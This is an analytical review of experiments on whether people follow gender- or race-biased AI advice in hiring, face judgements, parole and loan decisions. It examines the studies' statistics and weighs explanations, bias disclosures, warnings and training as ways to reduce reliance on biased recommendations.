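Participants applied both halves of the stereotype to a similar extent. They gave masculine traits to men more often than to women, by 6 percentage points (40% against 34%), and feminine traits to women more often than to men, by 4 points (35% against 31%). Dallimore and colleagues conclude that stereotypes of men persist more strongly. Participants seem to stereotype men but hardly women if we compare the traits given to each gender, because men got more masculine than feminine traits (40% against 31%) while women got about as many of each (34% against 35%). But that comparison is also affected by participants choosing masculine traits more often overall.

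The resistance to advice about men could have the same cause. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often participants accepted each kind of trait with how often they had chosen it for men and women without advice. If participants had already shown the same difference for men's faces without advice, they were not especially resistant to the advice itself.

In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote career recommendations for people described in short biographies, some of them working with a language model biased towards gender stereotypes. Students who used the biased model had nearly four times the odds of recommending a stereotypical occupation as those who used a neutral one, even though they wrote the final text themselves.

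| Essays recommending a stereotypical occupation | Neutral model | Biased model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed occupations for men | 62% | 74% | +12 points |
| Female-typed occupations for women | 15% | 70% | +55 points |

Students using the biased model stereotyped men and women at almost the same rate. But the bias changed their recommendations for women far more, because students using the neutral model recommended male-typed occupations to most people of either sex, including 60% of the women. *Contaminated Collaboration* attributes this to a masculine default in the language model, though the students may have had the same default. The neutral model is also an imperfect baseline, since 39% of all essays written with it recommended a stereotypical occupation, compared with 45% in the control group.

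### Descriptions instead of labels

In their third experiment, Allan and colleagues replaced the highlighted traits with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They gave the model three traits at a time and asked it to describe a person's character in about 30 words, without gendered pronouns or mention of appearance. The prompts did not include the faces, so the same description could accompany a man or a woman. Participants read a description beside each face and picked three traits from a list of nine.

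The researchers asked the model to use the three traits word for word, so that participants could find them in the list. Even after many attempts, it didn't do this consistently, and the descriptions contained an average of 2.3 to 2.4 of the three. In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the requirement, and the masculine descriptions contained only about one of their three traits. Participants still followed the advice about as much as before, so they must have been responding to its meaning and not only matching words.

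The ratio for challenging advice rose significantly, from 0.29 in the second experiment to 0.45 in the third (*p* = 0.005). The ratio for reinforcing advice rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, which could be due to chance. Allan and colleagues conclude that natural language makes challenging advice in particular more persuasive.

That conclusion needs more support than these two tests provide. The challenging ratio rose by 0.16 and the reinforcing ratio by 0.05, but the conclusion depends on the difference between these rises. That difference is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.08 by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, so it is not statistically reliable.

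The choice of comparison also matters, because the third experiment recruited people through the same online panel as the first, whereas the second used a different panel and an older sample. Between the first and third experiments, the reinforcing ratio also rose, from 0.37 to 0.51, and the same kind of calculation suggests that this rise was reliable. Descriptions may therefore make both kinds of advice more persuasive. Testing this properly would require randomly assigning people to either labels or descriptions within one experiment.

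The results are also weak evidence about the value of explanations. Allan and colleagues call the highlighted traits "black-box" recommendations and the descriptions explanations, but the descriptions restated the same judgment in sentences without giving any reason for thinking that a person was kind or competitive. A fluent paragraph may seem more carefully thought out than a highlighted word, or may hold people's attention for longer.

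#### Neutral descriptions

In the last two experiments, some participants read descriptions built from neutral traits. Afterward, their bias was no longer statistically detectable in the third experiment (*p* = 0.14) but was still detectable in the fourth (*p* = 0.042), where GPT-3.5 wrote more freely. Those *p*-values are not far apart, so they are weak evidence that the two results differ. The experiments differed more clearly in how often participants took the advice. Participants chose the neutral traits significantly less often in the fourth experiment, and the researchers think this is why the descriptions no longer removed the bias.

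The task's design may explain much of the effect of neutral advice. Participants choose only three traits per face, so each neutral trait they accept leaves one fewer choice for a masculine or feminine trait. Their measured bias can therefore fall even if their view of the person hasn't changed. This is another reason not to substitute neutral advice for a no-advice condition.

### Strangers' faces and an old model

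The researchers used only faces of young white adults to keep stereotypes about race and age out of the results, but stereotypes of men and women may differ by race and age. For example, people might be more willing to accept advice that an older man is gentle than the same advice about a young man.

The task had no correct answers either. Participants had no evidence against the AI's view that a stranger was ambitious, for example, and no financial reason to question it, since everyone was paid about $3 for a 20-minute session whatever they chose. The Dutch participants could read an evaluation that contradicted the algorithm's score, and most sided with the evaluation. A recruiter with a full résumé might similarly absorb much less than 30–50% of an AI's bias. Allan and colleagues acknowledge that their task is remote from real decisions, but point out that it would be unethical to test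 biased systems where people could be harmed.

GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date. This affects how persuasive the descriptions were more than the direction of the bias, which the researchers controlled through the traits they supplied. A current model could write more convincing descriptions and defend them if participants questioned it, which none of the four experiments allowed. It could also analyze the photograph and link its judgment to a detail such as a smile.

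The paper analyses only participants' choices, not their answers to the questions about the AI at the end, so it provides no evidence on whether they thought the biased advice was fair. The experiments also didn't test whether participants' own first impressions had changed, because participants judged no more faces after the advice stopped.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* tested whether viewing AI-generated images changes people's implicit gender bias, meaning their automatic associations. Stereotypical images did not increase this bias, but people who saw counter-stereotypical images had less of it than people who saw only gender-neutral ones. Yet fewer than 5% of participants preferred counter-stereotypical images of women and men. Most wanted images to reflect the actual numbers of women and men in society or to be more balanced than that.

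## Whether people in hiring experiments follow bias in either direction

The Dutch teacher experiments and the first-impressions experiments found that people moved further towards stereotypical advice, but baseline bias could explain much of the difference. The résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues is a better test because it included advice biased in each direction, neutral advice and a round with no advice. Its participants followed the biased advice in both directions.

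### Choosing between equal applicants

The 528 participants, all US residents, screened applicants for jobs drawn from 16 occupations. Eight were high status, paying $110,000–135,000 a year, and eight were low status, paying $30,000–35,000. Each participant saw only high-status or only low-status jobs.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was of yet another race. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included partly to disguise the purpose of the experiment. The other four were about equally qualified, because the researchers had asked 40 people to rate a larger set of work histories and kept the most similar ones. The résumés signalled race through names, such as Jamal Washington, and roles in organizations, such as treasurer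 of the Asian Student Union.

Participants made their first set of choices without advice. For the next three sets, a green tick marked the two applicants whom a simulated AI recommended:

- Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white applicant.
- Severely biased advice recommended both white applicants or both non-white applicants.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as real language models do, or favoured the other group that often.

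Each participant saw all three kinds in random order. Picking three of the four qualified men meant choosing two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places. They discarded 345 of the 2,300 decisions because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI had recommended each group, which left 1,526.

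### Severe bias in both directions

The table shows the estimated probability that participants gave two of the three places to white applicants. The shifts are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Severely biased advice | No advice | With advice | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-status jobs, favours white applicants (congruent) | 49% | 90% | +41 |
| High-status jobs, favours non-white applicants (incongruent) | 49% | 9% | −40 |
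| Low-status jobs, favours non-white applicants (congruent) | 41% | 14% | −28 |
| Low-status jobs, favours white applicants (incongruent) | 41% | 85% | +43 |

For high-status jobs, congruent and incongruent advice had nearly identical effects. For low-status jobs, incongruent advice moved people about 16 points further than congruent advice, which is the opposite of selective adherence.

That 16-point difference is fragile, however. If *I* and *C* are the results with incongruent and congruent advice for low-status jobs, and *b* is the result without advice, the difference between the two shifts is

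(*I* − *b*) − (*b* − *C*) = *I* + *C* − 2*b*

Any error in *b* is therefore doubled in the comparison. With neutral advice, participants favoured white applicants for low-status jobs 54% of the time rather than 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Congruent advice is stronger by 9 points if the starting point is 54%, but the two are equal if it is 49%, the figure for high-status jobs without advice.

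Congruent advice did not consistently move people more than incongruent advice. Averaged over both kinds of job, congruent advice moved people by 34 points and incongruent advice by 42 when measured from the round without advice. When measured from neutral advice, congruent advice moved them by 41 points and incongruent advice by 35. Neither starting point is ideal, because neutral advice may itself influence people and the round without advice always came first, when participants were new to the task.

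Two other results count against selective adherence. The stereotype that links white people with competence is strong when they are compared with Black or Hispanic people but barely exists when they are compared with Asian people. Under selective adherence, congruent advice should therefore have had a larger effect in the first two comparisons. Wilson and colleagues found no reliable sign that the advice's effect depended on which groups participants compared. Participants' own stereotypes, measured by a reaction-time test and a questionnaire, did not reliably predict their choices either. The experiment could have missed small effects of both kinds, because dividing participants by race, job status and advice leaves few people in each group.

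According to the University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, choices followed severely biased advice around 90% of the time. This figure refers to which group got two of the three places, not to the share of all places that group received. Participants who accepted both recommendations still had to give the third place to someone else, usually from the other group.

If participants favour white applicants 90% of the time, each white applicant has a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white applicant 55%. Without advice, both have about a 75% chance. The advice therefore seriously harms equally qualified non-white applicants, but it excludes about 45% of them, not 90%.

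### When "congruent" advice contradicts the stereotype

The labels for moderately biased advice can mislead readers comparing congruent with incongruent results. To set a realistic level of bias, Wilson and colleagues had three language models rank résumés that differed only in their signals of race. The models usually ranked white applicants higher, for both low-status and high-status jobs. The researchers called advice that copied this preference "congruent/moderate" and advice that reversed it "incongruent/moderate".

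For low-status jobs, "congruent/moderate" advice therefore contradicted the stereotype, favouring white applicants about 77% of the time. Someone screening housekeepers with "congruent" advice could see the AI favour white applicants in the moderate round and non-white applicants in the severe one.

| Label in the study | Job status | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did | Shift from no advice | Direction by stereotype |
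|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent/moderate | High | 74% | 75% | +26 | Congruent |
| Incongruent/moderate | High | 26% | 25% | −24 | Incongruent |
| Congruent/moderate | Low | 77% | 70% | +29 | **Incongruent** |
| Incongruent/moderate | Low | 24% | 23% | −19 | **Congruent** |

Under the original labels, "congruent" advice appears to move people by 27 points and "incongruent" advice by 22, averaged over both kinds of job. When the labels follow the stereotype, congruent advice moves people by 22 points and incongruent advice by 27. The difference is too small to mean much either way, but a reader who took the original labels at face value would see slight support for selective adherence in data that lean slightly against it.

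Participants' choices matched the moderately biased advice very closely. But each person saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, which is too little to reveal a pattern, so the match does not show that they noticed the bias and accepted it.

### People who called the advice unimportant

At the end, 15% of participants said that the AI's recommendations had not been important to their decisions. These people's choices differed from their choices without advice by an average of 4% under severe congruent bias and 49.3% under severe incongruent bias.

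Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who discount advice can more easily resist a bias they recognise. This would fit the prediction that public attention makes bias that matches stereotypes easier to spot. It would also mean that sceptical users protect applicants only from familiar biases.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and 15% of participants is only about 80 people. If they were spread evenly over both kinds of job and both directions of bias, each combination had about 20 people. Those who saw incongruent advice also moved slightly more than participants as a whole, which is unexpected if they gave the advice little weight.

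Another problem is that participants rated the advice after using it. Some may have called it unimportant because they had just rejected it, while others may have called it unimportant because they didn't realise they had followed it or didn't want to admit it. If people who had rejected the advice were more common among those who saw congruent advice, the two groups would differ even if familiar bias were no easier to spot. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed any bias.

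Lead author Kyra Wilson said in a comment published by the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but the main results are less encouraging. Recommending only white applicants for high-status jobs is about as obvious as racial bias in hiring can be, and it still shifted participants' choices by 41 points overall.

### Taking an association test first

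Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the other half afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort faces or surnames from two racial groups along with words such as "competent" and "unskilled". Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

Participants who screened résumés first favoured white applicants more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference was smaller or reversed. The interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), so taking the test first probably made choices less stereotypical overall.

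It is much less clear which choices changed. People who had taken the test first preferred Black applicants 13 points more and Hispanic applicants 12.7 points more for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the main change was for low-status jobs, where people who had taken the test first preferred Asian applicants 12.6 points less. None of the individual comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant, so the University of Washington's statement that bias "dropped 13%" is too definite.

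The experiment also did not show that the test made people more resistant to biased AI. If the test had done so, the effect of task order should have depended on what advice people saw, and there was no sign of that (*p* = 0.62). Participants could have become slightly less likely to choose white men for high-status jobs in every round, including the one without advice, while the AI influenced them as much as before.

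It is also unclear how the test produces its benefit. Participants' scores did not reliably predict their choices, so the benefit may not depend on having a strong unconscious bias to correct. Participants may simply have worked out what the experiment was about after spending five minutes sorting Black and white faces alongside words about competence.

### What happens when people notice the bias

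Most people in the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach missed the bias, but some noticed it, so the two groups can also be compared. Wilson and colleagues describe the study as about bias towards German or Turkish candidates, but its biased algorithm favoured only Germans.

Participants judged eight male applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. Some applicants were paired so that both men had equivalent qualifications, but one had a German name and the other a Turkish name. The unbiased algorithm gave both men in a pair nearly the same score out of 100, while the biased one scored the Turkish applicant about 10 points lower. Participants could change any score with a slider. They then saw the algorithm's two finalists for each job. The biased algorithm's finalists never included a Turkish applicant.

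Participants partly corrected the bias, removing about 4 of its 10 points on average. This estimate compares their corrections with those made by people who saw unbiased scores. For the first pair of applicants for the management job, for example, people using the biased algorithm raised the Turkish applicant's score by 3.9 points more than the comparison group did and lowered the German applicant's by 2.7 points more, which closed 6.6 points of the gap. The same calculation gives 4.6, 3.6 and 2.1 points for the other three German–Turkish pairs.

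#### Who noticed

Of the 130 people who saw biased scores, 54 (42%) said the algorithm had favoured Germans, as did 15 (12%) of the 130 people who saw unbiased scores. Some of the 54 were therefore probably guessing, or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If people who missed the bias guessed at the same 12% rate, only about a third of those who saw biased scores noticed it.

People who reported the bias rated the algorithm as much less fair than those who missed it did, with averages of 2.44 and 3.80 on a five-point scale. Those who missed the bias thought the algorithm was about as fair as other participants thought the unbiased one was (3.67).

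The link between noticing the bias and acting on it was weaker. People who made larger changes to the scores were no more likely to report a bias. They may have seen that particular scores did not match the applicants' qualifications and fixed them one at a time, without seeing that the errors had a pattern. But people who disliked the algorithm's choice of finalists did report bias more often:

| Reported the bias, among people who saw it | Satisfied with the finalists | Dissatisfied with the finalists |
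|---|---|---|
| Management job | 23% | 52% |
| Software job | 25% | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, relying less on the algorithm led people to notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite the study as evidence for the reverse, that people rely less on advice once they notice it is biased. The data can't establish either causal direction. Participants were asked about bias at the end, after they had seen two shortlists with no Turkish names, and those shortlists could have made them both dissatisfied and suspicious.

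Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also claim some evidence of selective adherence, because people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores for the management job more. The correlation was small (0.16) and the only significant one of six. Its *p*-value of 0.012 is also consistent with a calculation that included all 260 participants, half of whom saw unbiased scores and had no bias to correct. The correlation between negative feelings and missing the bias appears to have the same weakness.

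#### When people know from the start

People may follow biased advice even when they know about the bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

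Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. This may be because they earned more if the person they chose did well at adding up numbers or repaid more of a loan. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

The advice had limited influence, though. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it in 55% of cases, when choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched it in half. They add that people tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own leanings. Baseline bias alone could produce this pattern, without selective adherence. In the full paper, they make the more relevant comparison with people who had no AI, and find that participants' choices reflected their own preferences equally with and without it.

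### An earlier test with men and women

Researchers began studying how bias passes from AI to recruiters before modern language models existed. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment run in 2019. The researchers collected real biographies from the internet and removed names where they could, but pronouns still revealed gender. Participants read eight biographies, four from one occupation and four from a similar one, such as surgeons and physicians, and had to pick the four from the first occupation.

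Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simple model based on which words appeared in a biography, a neural network, or a random choice. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of women correctly identified minus the percentage of men, so a negative number means bias towards men.

| Occupation | People alone | Word model | People with word model | Neural network | People with neural network |
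|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | −6 | **−16** | **−16** | **−7** | −3 |
| Paralegal | **+9** | **+23** | **+15** | **+11** | +3 |
| Teacher | **+10** | +4 | +7 | +3 | +2 |

*Bold figures are statistically significant.*

Peng and colleagues conclude that the word model passed its bias to people, while an unbiased neural network removed people's own bias. However, by their own figures, the network significantly favoured men as surgeons and women as paralegals. The surgeon result for the word model is also less clear, because people who saw random recommendations significantly favoured men too, by 13 points. A gap of that size may not have required a biased model.

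The stronger finding is that people accepted different systems' mistakes at different rates, although every system looked the same on screen. For surgeons, participants accepted 81% of the word model's wrong recommendations, 65% of the neural network's and 56% of the random ones. The researchers suggest this is because the word model's reasoning is easier to understand. Participants never saw any reasoning, but a model that relies on individual words may make the mistakes a hurried reader would, which would make its errors look plausible.

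That matters for congruent bias, because a mistake that fits a stereotype can look plausible. The experiment can't test this because the word model's significant biases, towards male surgeons and female paralegals, both fitted stereotypes, and the researchers did not build a version with the opposite biases.

### Why some experiments find an asymmetry

The résumé-screening experiment found that AI bias strongly influenced people in both directions, while Green and Chen found that scores raising people's estimates of risk influenced them more when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results, but researchers have not tested most of them separately.

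The most important difference between the studies may be how much other information people had. Wilson and colleagues' applicants were nearly equal, so a participant who was unsure could accept the AI's choice with no apparent downside. Nobody earned more for choosing well. The Dutch participants, by contrast, saw written evaluations that contradicted the scores.

Selective adherence can also be hard to detect when advice is very persuasive. Suppose a stereotype multiplies the odds that someone follows a recommendation by 1.5. If they would otherwise follow it half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60% of the time. If they would otherwise follow it 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9:1 to 13.5:1, or 93%. The stereotype has the same strength in both cases, but an experiment would need many more participants to detect a difference of 3 points than one of 10.

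Time pressure probably makes people follow advice of every kind. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes to review five résumés, to resemble real screening. With more time, participants might have looked for reasons to reject the advice, and stereotypes could then have affected which recommendations they questioned. But everyone had the same amount of time, so the experiment can't show whether time made a difference.

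Records from a Danish recruitment agency offer indirect evidence that closer scrutiny reduces bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 searches for job candidates by professional recruiters, who could start from a list of 100 people that an AI recommended. They measured fairness by dividing women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances. In the 37,070 searches where recruiters consulted the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. The ratio rose at each step, from the candidates recruiters saw, to those whose details they opened, to those they contacted.

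By the same measure, severe advice in the American experiment produced a ratio of about 0.58 for high-status jobs (interview chances of 55% and 95%). The recruiters had much more freedom. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per search and contacted 23 people, and they could add candidates from their own searches. They also received feedback from the people they contacted. Any of these differences, or the recruiters' experience, could explain why they reproduced less of the AI's bias.

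The Danish system also hid names, photographs and gender, so recruiters could not simply compare the AI's choices with a gender stereotype about each candidate, though they may have guessed some candidates' gender from their work histories. In the American experiment, race was easy to notice. Someone who sees "Black Student Union" on a résumé may try to appear unprejudiced, particularly in a study run by a university. That would weaken selective adherence and could also explain why participants showed so little racial bias without advice.

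Unlike the participants in the first-impressions experiments, Wilson and colleagues' participants also had no clear baseline bias for the advice to build on. Real employers may well have one. In a 2004 field experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more replies than identical ones with Black-sounding names. If recruiters like these used biased AI, congruent advice would probably add to their bias.

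Incongruent advice can have less effect when people already lean against the stereotype. In a German hiring experiment reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, participants without advice already selected many candidates of foreign origin. Participants who received AI recommendations tended to select fewer, even though the researchers had expected the recommendations to help those candidates. The paper suggests that participants distrusted the algorithm. People do not always follow incongruent advice as readily as they did in the American experiment.

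The kind of decision may also matter. The Dutch participants decided who should lose a contract, and Green and Chen's clearest asymmetry involved scores that made defendants look more dangerous. Wilson and colleagues' participants decided whom to invite to an interview. People may be quicker to believe bad news about a group they stereotype negatively than to withhold an opportunity from it. An experiment could check this by giving people the same biased scores and asking some whom to hire and others whom to dismiss.

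## Whether explanations, warnings and training help

An employer or court worried about biased AI advice could show people how the AI reached its recommendation, warn them about bias, train them, or ask them to decide before they see the advice. These measures might make people follow the AI less, but that only helps if they reject bad advice and still follow good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, uses the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

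Suppose someone makes 14 decisions, each with two possible answers, and an AI recommends the right answer in 8 and the wrong one in 6. The table shows three ways they could respond.

| | AI right (8 cases) | AI wrong (6 cases) | Total overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Follows 5, overrides 3 | Follows 3, overrides 3 | 6 | 8 |
| More suspicious of all advice | Follows 4, overrides 4 | Follows 2, overrides 4 | 8 | 8 |
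| Better at spotting mistakes | Follows 7, overrides 1 | Follows 1, overrides 5 | 6 | 12 |

Suspicion leads to two more overrides but no more correct decisions, because one override fixes a mistake and the other creates one. Getting better at spotting mistakes leads to four more correct decisions with the same number of overrides. Someone who counted only overrides would think that only suspicion had helped.

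### Highlighting the words an AI relied on

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 600 people this same mix of 8 right and 6 wrong AI recommendations. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning five pence per correct answer. The AI's six mistakes all fitted a stereotype, because it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

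One group saw only the recommendations. Two other groups also saw the words in each biography that had influenced the AI most, coloured to show which answer they supported. The researchers had built two models that gave the same 14 recommendations but used different vocabularies:

- The task-related model used words such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".
- The gender-related model used pronouns and words such as "husband" and "wife", along with words such as "dance" and "engineering" that are much more common in one gender's biographies.

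Everyone therefore received identical advice, and only the visible reasons for it differed.

People who saw gender-related words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw task-related words. The researchers didn't ask the group without explanations to rate fairness, so it is unclear whether the gender-related words lowered the ratings or the task-related words raised them.

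People who saw gender-related words also overrode the AI more often than those who saw task-related words. In the two groups with explanations, those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations on average, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. But they overrode right and wrong recommendations alike. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with task-related words and 58.0% with gender-related words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

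The explanations did change how the mistakes were split between men and women. Without explanations, participants wrongly called 59% of male teachers professors, compared with 40% of female teachers. They wrongly called 41% of female professors teachers, compared with 22% of male professors. Both gaps were about 19 percentage points. Explanations with gender-related words narrowed both gaps, cutting the one for professors to about 10 points, while explanations with task-related words widened both.

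The gap for professors seems to have narrowed partly because participants made more mistakes about men, although the evidence for that increase was weak. Participants had become more willing to contradict a stereotype, whether or not it was right about the person they were judging.

The task-related words are more worrying because people who saw them corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men. A company could make a biased system look fair, and make people less likely to correct its mistakes, by choosing an explanation that leaves out gender.

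Schoeffer and colleagues left out mistakes that contradict stereotypes, such as labelling a woman teacher as a professor, because real systems make them less often. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to bias of that kind. If gender-related words simply make people more willing to call women professors, people who see those words would leave such mistakes uncorrected or make more of them.

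### Explaining the advice and disclosing its bias

Showing people that an AI uses gender can also make their decisions less equal. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the AI was biased against women's colleges.

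Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant. The chart helped people notice the bias when it involved gender directly, but not when it worked through universities. In both cases, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest the chart helped people rationalise the AI's predictions.

This seems to conflict with the professor experiment, where gender-related words made people's mistakes more equal. One possible reason is that the loan chart listed gender beside details such as loan size and the applicant's job, so people who disliked the use of gender could still find another reason to agree with the AI. The gender-related words gave people few acceptable reasons to agree. But the experiments also differ in task and format, so this is only a guess.

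After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the AI accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this figure above 80%. They then judged ten more. Among people who had no chart, this information made no significant difference to their decisions or fairness ratings. Telling some of them which universities were women's colleges made them more likely to call the AI unfair, but did not change their decisions.

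The disclosure led people who had the chart to accept more women, and it made acceptance rates significantly more equal when the bias worked through universities. However, their decisions were no more equal than those of people who had seen neither the chart nor the disclosure, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the damage from the chart. One participant who had learned of the bias still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

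In this experiment, the chart made participants more accurate and less fair, but the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women in the data repaid less often. Participants could therefore become more accurate by treating women worse.

### A chart of the AI's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested charts that show an AI's racial bias beside each recommendation. They asked 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of the three rounds varied between participants.

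The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. They did the same for men and women, and for differences in the share of each group denied parole. Participants were right about 60% of the time in every round. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, is an estimate of the accuracy gap that chance alone would produce for a participant who was right 60% of the time and ignored race and sex.

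| Average gap, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Parole denied, Black and white candidates | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Parole denied, men and women | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Accuracy gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

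Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, because the gaps in the first four rows shrank significantly across the three rounds. But the gaps would have shrunk anyway, because chance errors affect them less when people make more decisions. If someone judges four Black and four white candidates, making one more mistake with one group than the other creates a gap of 25 points, but the same mistake creates a smaller gap over 32 decisions. The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand found that the different numbers of decisions would not have a significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. On this calculation, the accuracy gaps give no evidence that participants were biased in any round, or that the charts helped.

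The paper also reports that the charts made participants better at denying parole to people who went on to reoffend. The average share of denials that were correct was 45% when participants worked alone, 53% with the AI and 63% with the charts. Small numbers may explain this result as well. Half the candidates had reoffended and participants working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% average is probably lower because some participants denied parole to very few people or to nobody.

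The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as how often participants agreed with the AI. Agreement was 58.9% without the charts and 56.6% with them (*p* = 0.305). Participants also rated the system less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than without them (73).

Even with equal numbers of decisions, this design could not show whether charts help people reject biased advice, because the advice was not biased. The AI was right half the time for every group, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers. Participants who trusted a recommendation more when the chart showed little bias would therefore not have made better decisions.

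### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

A different approach uses an algorithm to show people their own bias. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the first, people rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings whose hosts had distinctively Black or white names. The researchers then explained how a host's race can affect such ratings, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings.

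Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but believed an algorithm or another person had produced them, and still others saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their ratings. People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm, even when the ratings were their own. The pattern also appeared for age, gender and attractiveness, and among participants in the disadvantaged group. It did not appear for reasonable influences, such as a listing's star rating.

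In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge explains why people judge their own decisions differently from an algorithm's. When people examine their own decisions, they look for a conscious intention to discriminate and don't find one. They can't look inside an algorithm, so they judge it by its results, as they would another person.

In the last experiment, people were more willing to correct an algorithm's ratings, and their corrections made the ratings less biased. The researchers checked that the bias fell, which is better evidence than a rise in overrides alone.

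People who receive AI advice at work are in a harder position than the participants, who had a summary of many ratings and a hint from the researchers about which bias to look for. Recruiters, for example, usually have neither. The hint could also mislead someone with an unusual bias. A participant who had favoured Black hosts might read that guests tend to avoid them and rate them even higher.

### Warnings and training

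A short warning can greatly reduce an AI's influence, at least in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, asked 3,208 Americans for their views on political topics before and after they talked with a language model instructed to change those views. Some participants first read a warning that such models can sound confident but be wrong, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

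Without the warning, participants' views moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction of the model's arguments. The warning cut this movement by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model's arguments would support, but this did not detectably reduce the movement further.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it worked selectively. But every participant talked to a model meant to persuade them. Without a group that received accurate and balanced information, the study can't show whether the warning made people better at judging the AI's claims or just harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to preserve the benefits of accurate AI.

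Resisting an AI's influence would also have different effects in hiring, because a recruiter who does so falls back on their own judgment, including any bias they already have. If they favour white applicants for analyst jobs, ignoring an AI that favours Black applicants would leave that preference unchanged.

Warnings about group bias have helped less. The Italian and German professionals who knew that relying on an AI might lead them to discriminate still followed a biased AI as often as a fair one. In the bonus experiment, the paragraph about AI copying human bias had no clear effect on fairness ratings.

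One difficulty with warnings is that people don't notice when a biased AI influences them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the biased algorithm lowered their accuracy as much as the accurate one raised it. People who believe they have already ignored an AI have no reason to act on a warning about it.

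Longer training may raise people's confidence more than their skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults learned how language models work by playing the part of one during its training. They then rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire, scoring 55.2 compared with 51.4 in the control group. Someone can score well on such a questionnaire and still miss a biased shortlist. Wilson and colleagues tested an approach aimed at people's own prejudices and found no sign that taking an implicit association test weakened the AI's influence.

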